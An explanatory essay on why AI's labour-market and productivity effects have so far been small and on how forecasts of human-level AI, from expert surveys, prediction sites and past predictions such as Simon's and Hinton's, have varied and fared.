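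Managers can also deploy AI badly. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could automate or assist with 41% of work tasks today, but that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed. He blames poor data and a lack of training. Qubit reports that some experts at Anthropic's customers were unwilling to help build systems that might replace them. One manager complained that employees who saved ten hours a week with AI preferred to spend the time walking their dogs, a benefit that won't appear in any measure of the firm's output.

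Employers can also cut jobs before AI is able to do the work. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 28% of respondents in a European survey by the employment law firm Littler said their organisations had cut staff because of actual or anticipated use of AI, up from 13% in 2025. Cuts made in anticipation reflect what managers believe about AI, and employers may later have to rehire.

### Acemoglu's estimate

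In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, sets out the calculation. It uses four figures:

- Language models could affect about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages.
- Only 23% of these would be worth automating. This figure comes from a study of computer vision.
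- Automation would cut the labour cost of those tasks by about 30%.
- Labour makes up about half of the tasks' total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

The result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.0069, or 0.7%. (Erdil gets 0.8% because he converts the 15% cost saving into a productivity gain of 17.6% before multiplying.)

Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for better versions of today's language models, but he objects that the list of tasks AI can do will change within ten years. He cites a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, which didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Applying Acemoglu's method to that table would have missed almost everything people now use general models for.

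Acemoglu's estimate depends mostly on how many tasks AI will be able to do, which can't be determined from his data. If AI could affect 60% of tasks, weighted by wages, and all of them were worth automating, the same calculation would give 0.60 × 1 × 0.15 = 9%. If AI also cut the total cost of those tasks by 40% instead of 15%, it would give 24%. His method is sound for small changes, but simple multiplication becomes less accurate for changes that large.

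The executives' estimates suggest that Acemoglu's figure may be too low. An extra 0.2 percentage points a year for three years comes to 0.6%, nearly as much as he expected in ten. The two figures measure slightly different kinds of productivity, and the executives may be wrong, but if their forecast for the next three years is right, AI will add another 1.8%.

Erdil's objection doesn't establish how many tasks AI will learn or when. To estimate this, he starts from his earlier argument that AI mainly lacks a learning method as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between 10^30 and 10^45 operations in total, with each factor of ten equally likely. If the computation devoted to AI grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then argues that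 the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The range and the even spread across it are guesses, so this calculation is much weaker than his criticism of Acemoglu.

### Weak effects as evidence about ability

The economist Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five, ten or fifteen years. That seems right, because use is shallow, firms have barely begun to reorganise, and much of the data covers models from 2025 or earlier. The effects would be small at this stage whether or not AI eventually matches people at most tasks, so they should hardly change anyone's estimate of what AI will be able to do.

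The small effects are evidence against strong claims about what AI can do now. If the systems available in 2025 could have replaced most office workers cheaply and reliably, some firms would have done it and undercut their competitors, even if most were slow. The small effects are also evidence against forecasts that large economic effects will follow within months of an impressive test result.

Weak effects would be better evidence about AI's ability if they lasted. Suppose that in several years most workers used AI every day, firms had reorganised around it, and productivity had still hardly changed. Slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation, and the most likely one would be that AI couldn't do the tasks that delay the rest of the work.

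## Forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

AI's small economic effects so far are weak evidence of when it might match human performance across paid work, so people who want a date usually rely on forecasts, which range from 2027 to the end of the century.

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey in September 2026. The researchers had answered it in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, showed its users' median dates in July. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast on 10 November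 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, by task | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, by occupation | Every occupation, on the same terms | Even odds by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
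| Metaculus | Pass a fixed set of tests, one of them in robotics | Median October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | Outperform top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown |

The institute's median forecast of 2050 for AGI applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and a median that allowed for no AGI this century would be later.

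Metaculus's question is easier to settle because it names the tests. Among other things, a single system must hold a long conversation without judges identifying it as a machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, and direct a robot that assembles a model car. A system could pass all these tests and still be unable to run a payroll department. A less demanding Metaculus question, which doesn't require a robot, had a median forecast of August 2028. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on questions of this kind have moved from about fifty years away to about five.

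Different definitions explain only part of the spread between forecasts. "Every task" in the AI Impacts survey includes physical work such as wiring a house, while the institute excludes mainly physical occupations. The AI Impacts respondents gave the earlier date even though their definition was broader and they answered more than a year before the institute's panel, when GPT-5 didn't yet exist. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

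The choice of respondents matters too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and about a tenth replied. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at such venues.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Only 5% of US workers said the same about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff have seen unreleased models, but many of them write software, the work AI does best, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company.

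Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll from October 2026 in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. But only 19% said current methods are sufficient to reach it. At least three people therefore said AGI exists without saying that current methods can produce it, so some respondents probably hadn't thought carefully about the question.

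### How AI Futures arrived at 2027

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures authors, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without AI. By November every author thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

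The main reason was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, with AI perhaps responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 times as fast. In the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

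In half of the model's simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, a superhuman researcher appeared by February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations, such as one based on the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

A model that assigned the present such a low probability may have faults that this filtering can't remove, because the remaining simulations share its assumptions. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3-fold. The rough calculation would then give a much lower figure, 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24.

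The group had already changed its method in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that time horizons are a poor guide to when AI could replace a company's programmers, because nobody knows how long a horizon that would take or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They use the speed-up minus one, since a speed-up of one means no help. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, this excess is 0.5, and doubling it three times gives speed-ups of 2, 3 and then 5. This method avoids having to choose a horizon, but forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up amounts to replacing the programmers.

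### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked about tasks and occupations in all four surveys. The dates for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and the dates for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
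| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues, however, say that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as ability. If professional analysts can misread the question this way, some respondents may have done so too.

Grace and colleagues also point to differences between the two questions. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined automating a nanny or a priest may well give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in the abstract. Respondents may also think an occupation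 involves more than its component tasks.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the chance of success by given years, and the other half when the chance would reach given levels. On the task question, respondents given the first version put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those given the second put it 17 years away.

Grace and colleagues combine the answers by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Suppose five people put the chance of success by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The average is 44%, but the median is 30%, so the choice between them can move the forecast date by years.

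Grace and colleagues also extrapolated a date from past progress. They asked researchers how far their field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. A field that had covered 40% of the distance in ten years would need another fifteen to cover the rest at the same pace. The median answer implied human-level performance in the respondent's field in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. The respondents were estimating progress in areas of AI research, so the similarity to the forecast for tasks is not surprising.

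The forecasts depend so much on method that the exact year means little. The change between surveys is more informative because the questions stayed nearly the same. In 2016, even odds of machines being able to do every task were 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 they were 18 years away. Expectations had been nearer before 2016, though for a less demanding standard. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012–13 in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050. The survey defined this as machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

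### Simon's twenty years and Hinton's five

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". He had successes to extrapolate from, including Logic Theorist, a program he and his colleagues had built a decade earlier, which proved 38 theorems from a famous textbook of mathematical logic. By 1985 computers kept accounts and printed payrolls, but they couldn't drive a taxi or hold a conversation.

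Simon was also too optimistic about a much narrower task. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost forty years later.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that US radiology training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places and that radiologists' average income had risen by 48% since 2015. Regulators had approved hundreds of AI systems for reading scans. But in one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent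 much of the rest talking to patients and colleagues, supervising scans and teaching.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair correction to his forecast about scans, but his advice on training was still wrong, because hospitals that followed it would now have too few radiologists.

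### Go and the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts about Go, by contrast, overestimated how long success would take. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs of the time, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later.

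The Forecasting Research Institute collected a larger set of forecasts in a 2022 tournament. It asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how AI would do on several tests by 2025. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated scores on benchmarks of school mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

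The institute's newer panel may be making the same mistake. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 median for AGI comes from the same panel, so it may be too late. This is not strong evidence, because experts can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that benchmarks have little to do with whole occupations.

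### Schrittwieser's forecast for 2026

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo's successors at DeepMind, extended two trends in the blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He predicted that models would work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. The table compares both predictions with several measures.

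| Claim | Measure | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of autonomous work by mid-2026 | METR's 50% time horizon | About 12 hours (February 2026), at least 16 hours (March) | Yes |
| | OpenAI's internal research tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% completed without help in March, 35% in October | No |
| Matching experts across many industries by the end of 2026 | GDPval | GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of comparisons (released December 2025) | Yes |
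| | Remote Labor Index | 15.8% of projects acceptable (July 2026) | No |
| | GDPx | Best score 12%, and zero for every model in law (November 2026) | No |

Schrittwieser based his forecasts on METR's time horizons and GDPval, so those are the fairest measures of whether he extrapolated well. On both, AI models reached the levels he forecast months before the dates he gave.

The eight-hour forecast was more demanding. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes in August 2025, so horizons had to double 1.8 times to reach 480 minutes by the end of June 2026. That meant doubling about every six months, a little faster than the seven months METR had measured over the long run. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks also helped him, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.56. If the same factor applied to Claude Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would be about 7.7 hours on the original tasks, just short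 of the forecast. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would still be more than ten hours.

Matching experts on GDPval within fifteen months required much less progress, because Claude Opus 4.1 was already winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with them when Schrittwieser wrote.

People who read his post as a prediction about jobs would judge it differently. A manager who hears that AI can work alone for a day will probably expect it to finish the work, not to finish it half the time. An 80% success rate is closer to that expectation, and a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks could reach 80% only on tasks of under two hours. An AI that could replace experts in many industries should also complete more than one freelance project in six. Unless people agree on the measure beforehand, optimists and sceptics can both claim that the forecast proved them right.

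### Tests that fall early and jobs that last

These cases suggest that AI succeeds on well-defined tests sooner than forecasters expect but takes over whole jobs later. AI won at Go and reached Olympiad gold sooner than most experts expected, but it has not replaced radiologists, and robotaxis arrived years after their makers promised. Schrittwieser's forecast similarly held for the measures he extrapolated but failed on tests of complete projects.

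A plausible reason for such a pattern is that results on well-defined tests can be checked, which suits the way developers train AI. But a job includes work that an outsider may not think of, such as a radiologist's phone call to a surgeon.

But the evidence is weak. If errors were equally likely in either direction, all four cases (Go, the Olympiad, radiology and robotaxis) would fit the pattern 1 time in 16. That would be modest evidence if the cases were a random sample, but people remember these cases because the forecasts failed so badly.

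Some cases don't fit this pattern. Chess is as well defined as Go, yet Simon's forecast for it was about thirty years too early. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving through traffic as an example of work that would be very hard to automate, and Waymo's cars now do it every day. Forecasts about part of a job can therefore also be too cautious. The date of a forecast may matter as much as the kind of task, because Simon wrote before researchers had the data and computing power to train large neural networks.

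The AI Impacts surveys provide another reason for doubt. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. They also gave later dates for three of the four named occupations, all except AI researcher. One might expect experts who had consistently underestimated AI on defined tasks to move most dates earlier as they learned from their mistakes. These are revised opinions rather than results, and different people answered each time, so they show only that researchers did not see a simple pattern.

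Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. The 2023 survey will eventually supply more such forecasts. Its respondents thought 33 of 39 tasks, including folding laundry, had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, and they expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. They also estimated when AI could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants. Grace and colleagues chose these tasks and occupations before anyone knew the results, so the forecasts will be a better test of the pattern than a collection of famous mistakes.
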